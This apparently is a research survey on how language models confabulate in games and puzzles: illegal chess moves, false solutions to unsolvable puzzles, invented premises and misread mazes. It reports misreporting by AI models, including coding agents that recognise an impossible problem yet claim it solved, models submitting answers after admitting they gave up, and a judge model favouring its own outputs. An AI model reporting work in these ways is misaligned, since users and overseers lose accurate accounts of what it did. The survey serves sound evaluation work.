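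Even a low rate of illegal moves adds up over a game. If a fraction *p* of a model's moves are legal and its errors are independent, the probability that it makes *n* moves with no illegal one is *p*ⁿ. At 98%, o3's rate when it saw the position, fewer than half of 40-move games would have no illegal moves. The best current models do better, according to *ChessBench* (2026), a summary by Claude of a leaderboard of the same name. The leaderboard multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games with no illegal move, which gives 0.915 for GPT-5.4, 0.890 for GPT-5.5, 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.764 for Claude Fable 5. Neither factor can exceed 1, so GPT-5.5 made an illegal move in at most 11% of its games, or about one illegal move in every 340 if games last 40 moves. These figures are second-hand and only a rough guide.

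The same summary concludes that leading models have no adequate internal model of the board. Its main evidence is that giving a version of Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But 27% of its moves were still illegal with the list in front of it, and those errors can't come from failing to work out which moves are legal. And a model that breaks the rules once in several hundred moves must be keeping track of the position fairly well somehow.

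Forfeits also greatly understate how often a model's first answer is illegal when the rules allow retries. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes Kaggle's Game Arena, where models receive no list of legal moves but get three retries before they forfeit. Yao and colleagues allowed ten retries. With three retries, a model whose attempts were independent and illegal 10% of the time would forfeit only once in 10,000 turns.

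A low average error rate can also hide frequent errors in particular situations. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a study of the dice game Ludo unrelated to Peper and colleagues' LudoBench, found that Qwen-Plus made illegal moves only 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the dice would have carried a piece past the finishing square, which the rules forbid. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found fewer illegal moves with each new GPT version, but every GPT model tested still made illegal moves at least 70% of the time in positions unlike the training data.

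### Does legal play show a sound grasp of the position?

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether a high rate of legal moves shows that a model has learned the rules and tracks the board accurately. They trained 24 small models only on lists of chess moves. The best of these made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games, so someone watching a few games would probably see no errors.

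They then asked whether the models were sound. For a legal sequence of moves *s*, let *W*(*s*) be the set of moves the rules allow next, and let *m*(*s*) be the model's choice. The model is sound if

*m*(*s*) ∈ *W*(*s*) for every legal sequence *s* that doesn't end the game.

No one can check every sequence, but one counterexample is enough to disprove soundness. To find counterexamples, Balogh and Jelasity had a program play White against each model. For each legal move, the program looks up the probability the model would give to each possible reply. It then plays the move after which the model gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The program plays to reach positions in which the model is likely to make an illegal move, not to win.

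None of the 24 models was sound, and the adversary succeeded against most of them in nearly every game. One of the most robust models was trained on 16 million human games. From familiar openings, it made an illegal move in about 11% of games against an opponent playing random moves, and in just under 39% against the adversary. When games began with 60 random moves instead, the adversary's success rate rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model had seemed sound because good moves tend to keep a game close to those in its training data. It had learned which moves people usually make, and these are nearly always legal.

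A simple classifier can read the board position fairly accurately from a model's internal activity, which other researchers have taken as evidence that the model uses a board to choose its moves. Balogh and Jelasity also tested an adversary that tried to make this decoded board as inaccurate as possible. It was much less effective than the first adversary at provoking illegal moves. When it did provoke one from a model with a large training set, the move was usually illegal on the decoded board as well, so the model apparently didn't use the board information it had.

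A model that fails once in a million positions is unsound, though it could still be reliable enough for most purposes, so success rates are more informative than the verdict alone. Balogh and Jelasity's models also had only 86 million parameters and couldn't reason before moving. GPT-5.5 may be far more robust. Its nearly perfect answers after 14 random moves suggest that it is, but random moves were a weak test of the smaller models. To find out, a tester would need to search for the positions in which GPT-5.5 is most likely to fail.

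A model can also stop making one kind of false claim while about half of its moves are still illegal. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) followed a small chess model through several kinds of training and tested it on 100 positions. After learning only to imitate examples, the model made legal moves 38% of the time and falsely announced checkmate 28 times. After two different courses of reinforcement learning, it made legal moves 52% and 61% of the time and no false checkmate announcements. It found the best move 9–10% of the time throughout. However, a model that never announced checkmate would also make no false announcements, so the test should count correct ones as well.

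### Checking an explanation

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, which connects a small language model to the neural network of a strong chess engine. Given a position as text, QUEEN names a move, predicts how the game will continue and explains its choice in prose, so each answer contains many claims. Its estimated rating is 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on the same scale and well above Gemini 3.1 Pro (2201) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2071).

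Bhaskar and colleagues used the engine Stockfish to check each recommended move and predicted continuation. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the player's expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. Both QUEEN and Gemini 3.1 Pro often recommended a good move but predicted a continuation that contained a mistake. On 1,000 ordinary positions, QUEEN's recommended move avoided a mistake 97.1% of the time, but its whole predicted line was free of mistakes only 66.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.0% and 63.0%.

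GPT-5.6 Sol graded the prose, using Stockfish's analysis as a reference. It scored each explanation from 1 to 5 separately for invented or bad moves, invented concepts (such as a "fork" that doesn't attack two pieces), and fluency.

| Average mark, out of 5 | Moves | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |

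The strongest player of the three was the worst at describing chess ideas accurately, which may be due to its training. In each round, Stockfish filtered out explanations whose moves were illegal or worse than before, but nothing checked the wording. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that false concepts could pass from one round to the next.

The judge's marks are weaker evidence than Stockfish's because the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was grading its own explanations alongside the others and gave itself the highest mark for concepts. That mark may be deserved, but it would be more convincing if a second judge or a panel of strong players agreed. A mark out of 5 also doesn't show how many claims were false.

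Software could check more of the prose than it did here. In a sample explanation that Bhaskar and colleagues printed, QUEEN describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square". Black's knights start on b8 and g8, so a simple lookup would catch this. An early version of the model had correctly answered 99.97% of direct questions about where pieces stood, which again shows that accurate answers to direct questions don't guarantee accurate prose. The claims in a typical explanation call for different kinds of checking:

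| Claim | What can check it |
|---|---|
| The knight on f8 is on its starting square. | A lookup, exactly |
| The knight can capture on f2. | The rules, exactly |
| This move forks the king and rook. | The rules, once someone has defined "fork" |
| This is the best move. | An engine, approximately in most positions |
| The bishop is now active. | A human or model judge |
| I chose this move because it wins space. | Neither an engine nor a judge that sees only the text |

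The last claim raises a separate problem, because a stated reason can be true of the position without being what led the model to its move. Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might copy the top move of the engine network inside it and then invent a justification, so they tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. It chose a different move from the network's top move in 53.8% of them. This rules out simple copying, but QUEEN could still have settled on its own move first and justified it afterwards. One way to test this would be to alter the reasons midway through an explanation and see whether the recommended move changes.

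## What do models do when a puzzle has no solution?

Some puzzles, such as the larger River Crossing puzzles, have no solution, so any solution a model offers to them is false. Unsolvable puzzles are the clearest test of confabulation that games provide, because a model can't get the answer right by luck, as it can with a solvable puzzle. If a maze is sealed, for example, the verifier can reject any route out of it without replaying the route.

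A model can also reply that no solution exists, or that it found none. Both replies are abstentions, and both are acceptable when the puzzle is impossible. If the puzzle is solvable, "no solution exists" is a false claim, but "I found none" is still true. A test therefore needs both solvable and impossible puzzles.

### Certifying that a puzzle is impossible

The best-known proof of impossibility concerns the 15-puzzle, in which 15 numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four tray with one gap. In its famous impossible version, every tile is in place except that 14 and 15 have changed places, and the gap is in the bottom right corner. The proof takes five steps:

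1. Read the board row by row, treating the gap as tile 16, and count the pairs in which the larger number comes first. The finished board has no such pairs. The 15–14 board has one.
2. Every move exchanges the gap with a neighbouring tile. If *k* other tiles lie between the two in reading order, the exchange is equivalent to 2*k* + 1 swaps of adjacent entries. Each of those swaps changes the count by exactly one, so every move changes the count by an odd number.
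3. Getting from a count of one to a count of zero therefore takes an odd number of moves.
4. Now colour the squares like a chessboard. Every move takes the gap to a square of the other colour. The gap has to finish in the corner where it started, so the number of moves must be even.
5. No number is both odd and even, so no sequence of moves solves the puzzle.

This short argument replaces a search of about ten trillion positions. The puzzle still fooled many people after it went on sale in Boston in 1879. On a solvable board, anyone who gets tiles 1 to 13 into place will find 14 and 15 in the right order. *Group Theory in School Mathematics?* (2026) suggests that players who ended up with the last two reversed therefore suspected their own mistake rather than an impossible puzzle.

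A similar parity test works for the smaller 8-puzzle, where 181,440 of the 362,880 arrangements are solvable. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) generated random 8-puzzle boards and used the test to discard the unsolvable ones. The discarded boards could have served as test cases certified to have no solution.

Some impossible boards have no known short proof. In the tabletop game The Genius Square, seven blockers occupy squares of a six-by-six grid, and the player has to fill the rest with nine pieces. *Using Integer Programming to Solve Games, Puzzles, and Ciphers* (2025) found that about 2% of more than 1.04 million boards are unsolvable, though the game's own dice never produce one. Colouring the grid like a chessboard shows why some of them are unsolvable. If all seven blockers are on one colour, 11 squares of that colour and 18 of the other remain, a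 difference of seven, but the pieces can cover a difference of at most five. Another 148 unsolvable boards fit none of the study's general explanations, so only the solver's computation shows that they are unsolvable.

Mazes are easier because a complete search takes little computation. In the small maze below, the player moves up, down, left or right from the top left corner to the exit. With the centre square open, there are four shortest routes, and every route passes through that square. The numbers in the table show how many steps it takes to reach each numbered square from the start after a tester blocks the centre.

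| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | wall | wall |
| 2 | 1 | wall | 3 | wall | wall |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | blocked | not reached | not reached |
| 4 | wall | wall | not reached | wall | not reached |
| 5 | wall | wall | not reached | not reached | exit |

The numbers come from a breadth-first search, a step-by-step method that would also have identified the impossible River Crossing puzzles. The search finds two new squares at each of the first three steps and none at the fourth. The exit isn't among the seven squares it reaches, including the start, so no route exists. The solvable and unsolvable mazes are well matched because they differ in only one square.

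### Ten games with built-in contradictions

In *HardcoreLogic*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 reasoning models on 5,250 text puzzles from ten games. Of these, 1,350 have no solution. The rest are solvable but harder or less familiar than standard puzzles.

| Game | What makes the puzzle unsolvable |
|---|---|
| Sudoku | No digit fits in one of the empty cells |
| Binario | One added digit contradicts the puzzle's only solution |
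| Skyscraper | Clues around the grid contradict each other |
| Kakurasu | Changed row or column totals can't all hold |
| Hitori | No choice of cells to erase satisfies all the rules |
| Minesweeper | One number no longer matches the mines around it |
| Zebralogic | The written clues contradict each other |
| Navigation | No path connects the start to the destination |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks may move only to the right |
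| Ciphers | Two worked examples use different encryption methods |

Most of these puzzles are convincingly unsolvable. If a Binario grid's only solution has a 0 in a certain cell, printing a 1 there leaves the grid with no solution. For the Tower of Hanoi, a breadth-first search confirms that the goal can't be reached. The ciphers are less certain, because Liang and colleagues don't describe checking whether a single method could explain both examples.

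Liang and colleagues told the models in every prompt that the puzzle might be unsolvable and gave them a format for reporting this. Models had about 32,000 tokens to reason and answer, and made four attempts at each puzzle. GPT-5 mini scored highest on the unsolvable puzzles, followed by GPT-5 and Grok 4, and MiniMax-M1 scored lowest. Closed models did better overall than open ones, but the researchers tested the closed models on a sample of only 600 puzzles to save money, so those scores are less precise.

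Liang and colleagues conclude that models that are better at solving puzzles are also better at recognising impossible ones, but their ranking has exceptions. A small DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters is near the bottom for overall accuracy but fourth on the unsolvable puzzles. Qwen3-235B, one of the best models overall, is fifteenth on them. The small model may simply be more likely to call any puzzle unsolvable.

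### Was the model right for a good reason?

Liang and colleagues examined a sample of correct "unsolvable" answers from four models. They called an answer justified if the model had identified why the puzzle was impossible, and unjustified if it had merely failed to find a solution. Answers from gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B were typically justified, while MiniMax-M1 more often gave unjustified ones.

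A Hitori puzzle shows what a justified answer looks like. The player shades cells so that no number appears twice among the unshaded cells of a row or column. Shaded cells can't share an edge, and the unshaded cells must form one connected group. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, print this grid with a reply from DeepSeek-V3.2:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
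| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Column d has three 2s in a row. At least two of them need shading, and since shaded cells can't touch, these must be d2 and d4. Cell d1 touches d2, so it stays unshaded. Row 1 has two 3s, so c1 needs shading. The corner cell d1 then has shaded cells on both open sides, which cuts it off from the rest of the grid. The model made essentially this argument, and it is correct.

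The split between justified and unjustified answers is useful, but the labels are too unreliable to support precise percentages. Three language models labelled the answers by majority vote, and people settled the cases where all three disagreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models' agreement was 0.27 overall, 0.02 for MiniMax-M1's answers and −0.02 for Qwen3-235B's. This scale can give low values when nearly every answer belongs in one category, which may have happened with Qwen3-235B, but agreement was also low overall.

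A program could replace some of this judgement. In the Sudoku puzzles, for example, a tester could ask the model to name a cell where no digit fits, then use a program to check that cell exactly.

Liang and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers to unsolvable puzzles into four types:

| Error type | What happens | Is there a false solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous reasoning | The model reasons its way to the conclusion that a solution exists | Yes |
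| Forced answer (they call it "mandatory response") | The model derives no valid solution but answers that there is one | Yes |
| Unable to deduce | The model reaches its token limit without an answer | No |
| Infinite repetition | The model repeats a passage and gives no usable answer | No |

The forced answer comes closest to making something up, because the model reports a solution its reasoning hasn't produced, even though the prompt allows it to answer "unsolvable". Forced answers were more common in the weaker models, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M1, which also repeated themselves more. The two stronger models mostly reasoned incorrectly or ran out of tokens. Running out of tokens isn't a false claim, so a model with a low detection score doesn't necessarily invent many solutions.

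### Why both error rates matter

Suppose a tester gives three imaginary models the same 100 solvable and 100 unsolvable puzzles. Model P always answers "unsolvable". Model Q always gives a solution. Model R sometimes answers "unsolvable", sometimes gives a solution, and sometimes reports that it found nothing.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solvable puzzles** | | | |
| Correct solution | 0 | 70 | 70 |
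| False solution | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| False "no solution exists" | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| "I found none" | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Unsolvable puzzles** | | | |
| Correct "no solution exists" | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| False solution | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| "I found none" | 0 | 0 | 30 |

On the unsolvable half of the test, P looks perfect and R looks mediocre. P's accuracy over the whole test is 50%, higher than Q's 35%, even though P can't solve any puzzles. The solvable half shows that P's answer doesn't indicate whether a puzzle has a solution.

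A tester therefore needs two error rates: how often the model offers a solution to an unsolvable puzzle, and how often it calls a solvable puzzle impossible. A simple measure of whether the model can tell the two apart is

*D* = P("no solution" | unsolvable) − P("no solution" | solvable).

P scores 100% − 100% = 0, and Q also scores 0. R scores 60% − 5% = 55 percentage points.

Even R's 5% false alarm rate would be a serious problem if unsolvable puzzles were rare. If 100 of 10,000 puzzles were unsolvable, R would correctly identify 60 of them but also label 495 solvable puzzles unsolvable, so only about one in nine of its "no solution" answers would be correct.

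Some models tend to claim that an impossible puzzle has a solution, while others tend to report "no solution" even when one exists. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) gave models logical formulas and asked whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies them. Many general-purpose models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, were strongly biased towards "yes" and missed almost all the impossible formulas as the formulas grew. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 did better, but their performance also declined as the formulas grew. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) used problems about people's preferences and found the opposite habit in some models. They returned the code for "no solution" whether or not a solution existed, and some did so far more often on larger problems, which suggests that they were reacting to difficulty.

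A model can behave like P with images too. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) tests models on unanswerable questions that people wrote about pictures of impossible objects and fictional figures, such as what a mechanical horse eats. LLaVA, a small open model, declined to answer 96.7% of them. It also declined 97.2% of answerable questions about photographs, so its *D* was slightly below zero.

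### Solving and detecting, side by side

Peng and colleagues' dataset, UnsolvableQA, supplies both halves of the test. Its test set has 398 solvable and 394 unsolvable puzzles, all posed as text, plus some competition mathematics. A program certifies every puzzle:

- In the game of 24, the player combines numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The program tries every possible expression, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.
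- In the Hamiltonian path and cycle puzzles, the player has to visit every point of a network exactly once. The generator removes crucial links or splits the network, and a logic solver confirms that no tour remains.
- For Hitori, the generator adds conflicting constraints and a constraint solver checks the result.
- For mazes, the generator finds a junction that all routes share, blocks it and confirms with a breadth-first search that the exit is out of reach.

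Peng and colleagues also tested the models on 87 solvable and 100 unsolvable 8-puzzle boards. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of solvable puzzles that the model solved, followed by the percentage of unsolvable puzzles that it identified as unsolvable.

| Solved / identified as unsolvable | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1, low effort | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 94 / 94 | 98 / 78 | 14 / 50 | 78 / 23 |
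| Hamiltonian cycle | 100 / 98 | 84 / 94 | 8 / 82 | 23 / 28 |
| Hamiltonian path | 100 / 90 | 84 / 96 | 50 / 86 | 14 / 33 |
| Hitori | 98 / 100 | 70 / 86 | 6 / 12 | 8 / 21 |
| Easy mazes | 99 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 95 / 100 | 0 / 86 |
| Hard mazes | 96 / 91 | 98 / 98 | 86 / 94 | 0 / 80 |
| 8-puzzle | 44 / 97 | 40 / 79 | 29 / 98 | 1 / 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro clearly distinguished solvable puzzles from impossible ones in the first six rows. In each row, it solved at least 94% of the solvable puzzles, so it called at most 6% of them unsolvable, and it identified at least 90% of the impossible ones. False solutions to impossible puzzles are therefore not inevitable, at least when the puzzle is text and the model has time to reason.

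The results for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, show why the test needs its solvable half. The model correctly identified 86% of the easy sealed mazes, which would be a respectable score by itself, but it solved none of the open ones.

The 8-puzzle results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 identified 98% of the impossible boards but solved only 29% of the solvable ones. It may have used the parity test, which is much easier than finding a solution of up to 31 moves, or it may have called most boards unsolvable. The published scores don't show which explanation is right because they don't separate false solutions from false claims of impossibility. Counting how often GPT-5.1 called a solvable board impossible would settle the question.

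Models could also reply that a puzzle was beyond their capabilities, but they rarely did. GPT-5.1 solved 8% of the solvable Hamiltonian cycle puzzles, yet it gave this reply to only about 2% of all the cycle puzzles. Peng and colleagues also trained small models to use these replies more accurately, though whether that training carries over to other tasks is a separate question.

### Impossible chess positions

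A chess position can be impossible too. White's pawns start on the second row and only move forward, so a white pawn can never stand on the first row. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models a line of text describing a position with a white pawn on g1, and asked which side was winning and by how much.

Four models gave the position a numerical evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it even, GPT-5.1 put White ahead by the equivalent of 2.5 pawns, and Grok 4.1 Fast put White ahead by 9.5. DeepSeek's model rated White 100 pawns ahead and certain to win. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and correctly named the pawn on g1 as the reason. The call to the sixth model, Kimi K2 Turbo, failed.

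Each of these numbers in effect rests on an invented premise, that the position could occur in a game. The error is hard to excuse because the prompt told the models to check for illegal positions first, specifically mentioned pawns on the first row, and said to return no number if the position was illegal. Checking the answers against a chess engine wouldn't have caught the error, because Stockfish also evaluated the position, at about five pawns in White's favour.

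The six models rejected between 44.2% (DeepSeek's model) and 96.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the 500 illegal positions. Gemini was the only one that reasoned before answering, which may have helped, but Hu and colleagues note that the models also differ in other ways.

The same study shows the opposite error, in which models reject legal positions. Hu and colleagues took legal positions without pawns and rotated them by 180 degrees, which keeps them legal. The six models wrongly described the rotated positions as illegal or impossible in 1,324 of 3,000 cases. In 818 of these, they based their refusal to answer on an invented premise, claiming that one side had more than one king when each side had exactly one.

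Three of the models had no failed calls, so their rejections of illegal and legal positions are easy to compare:

| | Illegal positions rejected | Legal positions from random play declined | Legal positions without pawns declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 2.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 15.8% | 52.8% |

Grok 4.1 Fast declined legal positions without pawns almost as often as illegal ones, so its rejections were very weak evidence of illegality when the board looked strange. GPT-5.1 was much better at distinguishing the two. The two sets differ in more than legality, though. A cleaner comparison would use pairs of positions that differ by one piece, like the pair of mazes that differ in one square.

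### Is it fair to demand a solution?

A prompt such as "Find the moves that restore the picture" implies that such moves exist. One could argue, with some justification, that a model which then produces a false solution is only trusting the user, as people trust that puzzles in a book can be solved. The wording of the prompt can change the result so much that a score means little without it.

When *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* removed the explicit option to report that no solution existed, detection of unsolvable problems collapsed for most models. The paper concludes that detection had depended on the prompt offering a way to express it, not on genuine reasoning. That seems a little too strong, since a model might work out that a problem is impossible and still follow an output format that leaves no room to say so. Reading the model's reasoning would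 help tell these cases apart.

Models don't always abstain from unanswerable questions, even when told how to. Saadat and colleagues explained in every prompt how to mark a question as unanswerable, but half of their prompts also listed four possible answers, all of them wrong. For pictures of fictional figures, adding the list cut GPT-4.1's abstention rate from 79.2% to 14.4%, GPT-4o's from 89.2% to 57.1%, and LLaVA's from 95.4% to zero. A multiple-choice puzzle test could suppress abstention in the same way.

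A prompt that demands a solution tests whether the model will contradict the user's assumption, as well as whether it can recognise an impossible puzzle. The test is still valid, because the model can object and a false solution is still false. But a tester should also run the same puzzles with a prompt that allows "no solution". If a model recognises a sealed maze under that prompt but draws a route when the prompt demands one, the difference shows how much the demand contributed to the error.

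The permissive wording mentions impossible puzzles, which may encourage models to call solvable ones impossible. This is another reason to include solvable puzzles in the test. The prompt should also offer "I found no solution" as a separate reply, so that a model that gives up doesn't have to claim it has proved the puzzle impossible.

### Pictures and the newest models

The lack of certified unsolvable puzzles in image benchmarks seems deliberate. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) draws ten-by-ten mazes and uses a breadth-first search to confirm that each has a route. *Uni-MMMU* does the same for its six-by-six mazes. The mazes in both have no loops, so each has only one route, and blocking any square on it would make the maze unsolvable. The existing search program could then certify that no route exists, but a model that gave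 a false route might only have overlooked the blocked square.

Evidence on the models of late 2026 is also indirect. In October 2026, *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested three of them on 50 extremely hard but solvable Sudokus, posed as text. In many of the failures, the model gave no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 puzzles. GPT-6 Astra ended in a technical error on 6 puzzles and GPT-6.1 Sol on 11, after up to 52 minutes. Hard puzzles with no solution might produce just as many unfinished replies, so testers should include some unsolvable puzzles small enough for the models to finish.

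Outside games, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) tested coding agents built on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on engineering problems with a planted flaw. As its title indicates, a model may recognise that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved. That would be more serious than the forced answers in *HardcoreLogic*, where the model had only failed to find a solution. The study also separates rejections that identify the planted flaw from those that claim a different defect. A game test could detect both problems by comparing the model's reasoning with its final answer and verifying any contradiction it names.

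## Do wrong answers come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning?

When a verifier rejects a route through a maze, it can identify the step that ran into a wall, but not why the model took that step. The model may have misread the image as having an opening there, in which case the rest of its reasoning could follow correctly from that error. Or it may have read the wall correctly and then lost track of it while planning. A clearer picture might prevent the first error but wouldn't prevent the second.

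### One wrong route, two diagnoses

In this maze, the player moves from a1 to the exit at d1.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | open | wall | exit |
| 2 | wall | open | wall | open |
| 3 | wall | open | open | open |

The only direct route is right, down, down, right, right, up, up. If a model answers "right, right, right", the verifier rejects the answer at the second move, which enters the wall at c1.

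The tester could have asked the model to transcribe the maze first. If the model had written the top row as "start, open, open, exit", its route would have been the shortest one through the maze it described, and its only mistake would have been misreading c1. If it had written "start, open, wall, exit", it would have read the row correctly and then planned a route through a wall it had just reported.

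A program can tell these cases apart by replaying the route twice, once in the true maze and once in the model's transcription:

| Legal in the true maze? | Legal in the transcription? | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Misreading |
| No | No | Faulty reasoning, plus misreading if the transcription is wrong |
| Yes | No | The model was lucky or didn't use its transcription |
| Yes | Yes | No error that affects the route |

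The third row shows the weakness of this control, which assumes that the model plans from what it wrote. Asking for a transcription may also change how the model works. A tester can instead give the model the same position as text, supply a correct transcription along with the picture, or change one mechanism of the puzzle and keep everything else fixed.

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested models on pictured puzzles like those in IQ tests. Even when the strongest models described a puzzle correctly, they got it wrong about 9–12% of the time. Most of these errors probably come from faulty reasoning, though an accurate description can still omit a detail needed to solve the puzzle.

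Labelling errors afterwards is less informative than any of these controls. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) attributes about 90% of the mistakes on picture questions to perceptual and reasoning errors combined. But a misread picture can cause a bad inference, so the labels alone don't show how many mistakes a better reading would have prevented.

### The same mazes as pictures and as text

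*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. It tests models on 110 generated mazes drawn in the style of an old video game. Models must state whether a route exists and, if so, give a shortest one. Unusually for an image benchmark, 31 of the mazes have no route.

On the 100 mazes of the main set, GPT-5.5 solved 96 from the picture, GPT-5.4 solved 91 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79. The Claude models did far worse, so Rodríguez Salgado gave two of them the correct maze as a grid of text symbols:

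| Mazes solved, of 100 | Picture, no reasoning | Picture, low reasoning effort | Text grid, low reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 31 | 90 |

The paper's main comparison for Sonnet, 6 against 80, changes both the format and the reasoning effort. With effort held at "low", the gap is larger, 2 against 80. Both models could evidently find routes, and most of their failures came from misreading the picture.

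In one published example of its written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 transcribed an unsolvable 9-by-9 maze as 11 by 11 and misplaced walls. It then reported a 14-step route that passed through walls in the real maze. In the other two published examples, it read a 5-by-5 maze as 7 by 7 and an 8-by-8 maze as 10 by 10. The two extra rows and columns each time suggest that the model added an imaginary frame, one cell wide, around each maze. A frame alone wouldn't invalidate a route written as a list of directions, so the misplaced walls probably caused the error.

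Rodríguez Salgado reaches the opposite conclusion about GPT-5.4, that it reads the image well but plans badly. Without reasoning, the model solved all eight nearly empty mazes but only one of 15 in which a quarter of the candidate cells were walls. The conclusion is plausible, but reading an almost empty grid is much easier than locating a dozen or more walls correctly. Only a text-grid test of GPT-5.4 without reasoning would show whether the failures came from misreading or bad planning, and Rodríguez Salgado ran that test only on Claude models.

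### A high score without visual planning

A person can often trace a route through a small maze by eye, but the models seem to search for one in text. In the visible traces, they first convert the picture into rows and columns of text, then try paths one step at a time, backing up whenever they hit a wall. This is slow. Gemini 3 Flash used about 15,000 tokens for every maze it solved, and GPT-5.5 at low effort used about 1,100.

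Rodríguez Salgado also told models to trace the path visually, without building a text grid or searching step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began listing rows anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this instruction and 19 with the usual one, a difference too small to mean much.

According to the paper, all the models use this strategy. For models whose reasoning is hidden, the evidence is indirect. They solve more mazes when they have more room to reason, and they run out of space on long routes. Still, the results show that a model can score 96% on a visual puzzle without planning visually. The strategy is useful for testing confabulation because a model that writes out its grid makes dozens of claims that a program can check.

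GPT-5.5 solved four of ten extra 20-by-20 mazes. Two of its six failures were unfinished answers, and one was a false claim that no route existed. In the other three, it gave the correct length for the shortest route, but the program rejected the route itself. Some of these routes may be valid, because the program accepts only routes on a stored list of at most 50 shortest routes, and a large maze can have more. Replaying the three routes would show whether they are valid.

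### Text has to be read too

A model given a puzzle as text doesn't have to interpret an image, but it still has to work out which symbols are next to each other. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard that can be. Its 900 puzzles come from six families in which the player must satisfy a condition on the whole grid, such as drawing one closed loop. In Bridges, the player connects numbered islands so that each has the stated number of bridges and all of them are linked. Models received the puzzles as grids of typed characters. The best of nine models, GPT-5 mini, solved 24% of the hard puzzles, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 10%.

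When a model reads a typed grid, one token can include parts of two neighbouring cells. Two rows with the same number of cells may then have different numbers of tokens, which makes it harder to tell which cell is above which. Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote the same puzzles as numbers separated by commas, so that the tokens matched the cells.

| Puzzles solved, all difficulties | Bridges, typed grid | Bridges, numbers | Undead, typed grid | Undead, numbers |
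|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.0% | 95.3% | 29.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.7% | 80.7% | 73.3% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.0% | 91.3% | 44.0% | 18.0% |

In Undead, the player places monsters so that the number visible along each line of sight, some of which are reflected by mirrors, matches the clues. Every model did worse on this puzzle with the new format. A failure on a text grid can therefore come from the format as well as from bad reasoning, so a tester should try more than one text format before blaming the reasoning. Adding a picture to the typed grid didn't reliably help either of the two models that could accept images.

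Maniparambil and colleagues then gave DeepSeek V3.2 tools for tracking the board in hard Bridges puzzles. One tool listed facts such as how many bridges each island still needed. With this and a tool for making moves, the model solved 46% of 50 puzzles, up from 40% without tools. Adding a third tool that redrew the board as a typed grid lowered the score to 42%. With the full set of tools, the model solved 50%.

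They conclude from this that the main bottleneck is extracting constraints from a spatial layout, not reasoning over them. The format results support this for Bridges, but the tool results are weaker evidence. The increase from 40% to 50% is five more puzzles, which could be chance. And if extraction were the main obstacle, a model given the constraints should have solved most of the puzzles, but it still failed on half of them.

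One experiment tested which reasoning errors do harm by giving DeepSeek V3.2 the first part of a correct solution with an error planted in it and asking the model to continue. An illegal move planted without comment cut its success rate by about 11 percentage points in both Bridges and Undead. Starting it down a wrong path cut the rate by 20.8 points in Bridges and 11.3 in Undead. Repeating the same line of reasoning made no measurable difference, even though repetition appeared in 33% of the model's own failed attempts and rule-breaking moves in only 4%. How often an error appears is therefore a poor guide to how many wrong answers it causes.

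The same traces show some honesty, since DeepSeek V3.2 wrote in 76% of the failed attempts that it was giving up, couldn't proceed or needed a solver. But if it then submitted a grid as the solution anyway, the user would not have known about that admission.

### Changing one mechanism at a time

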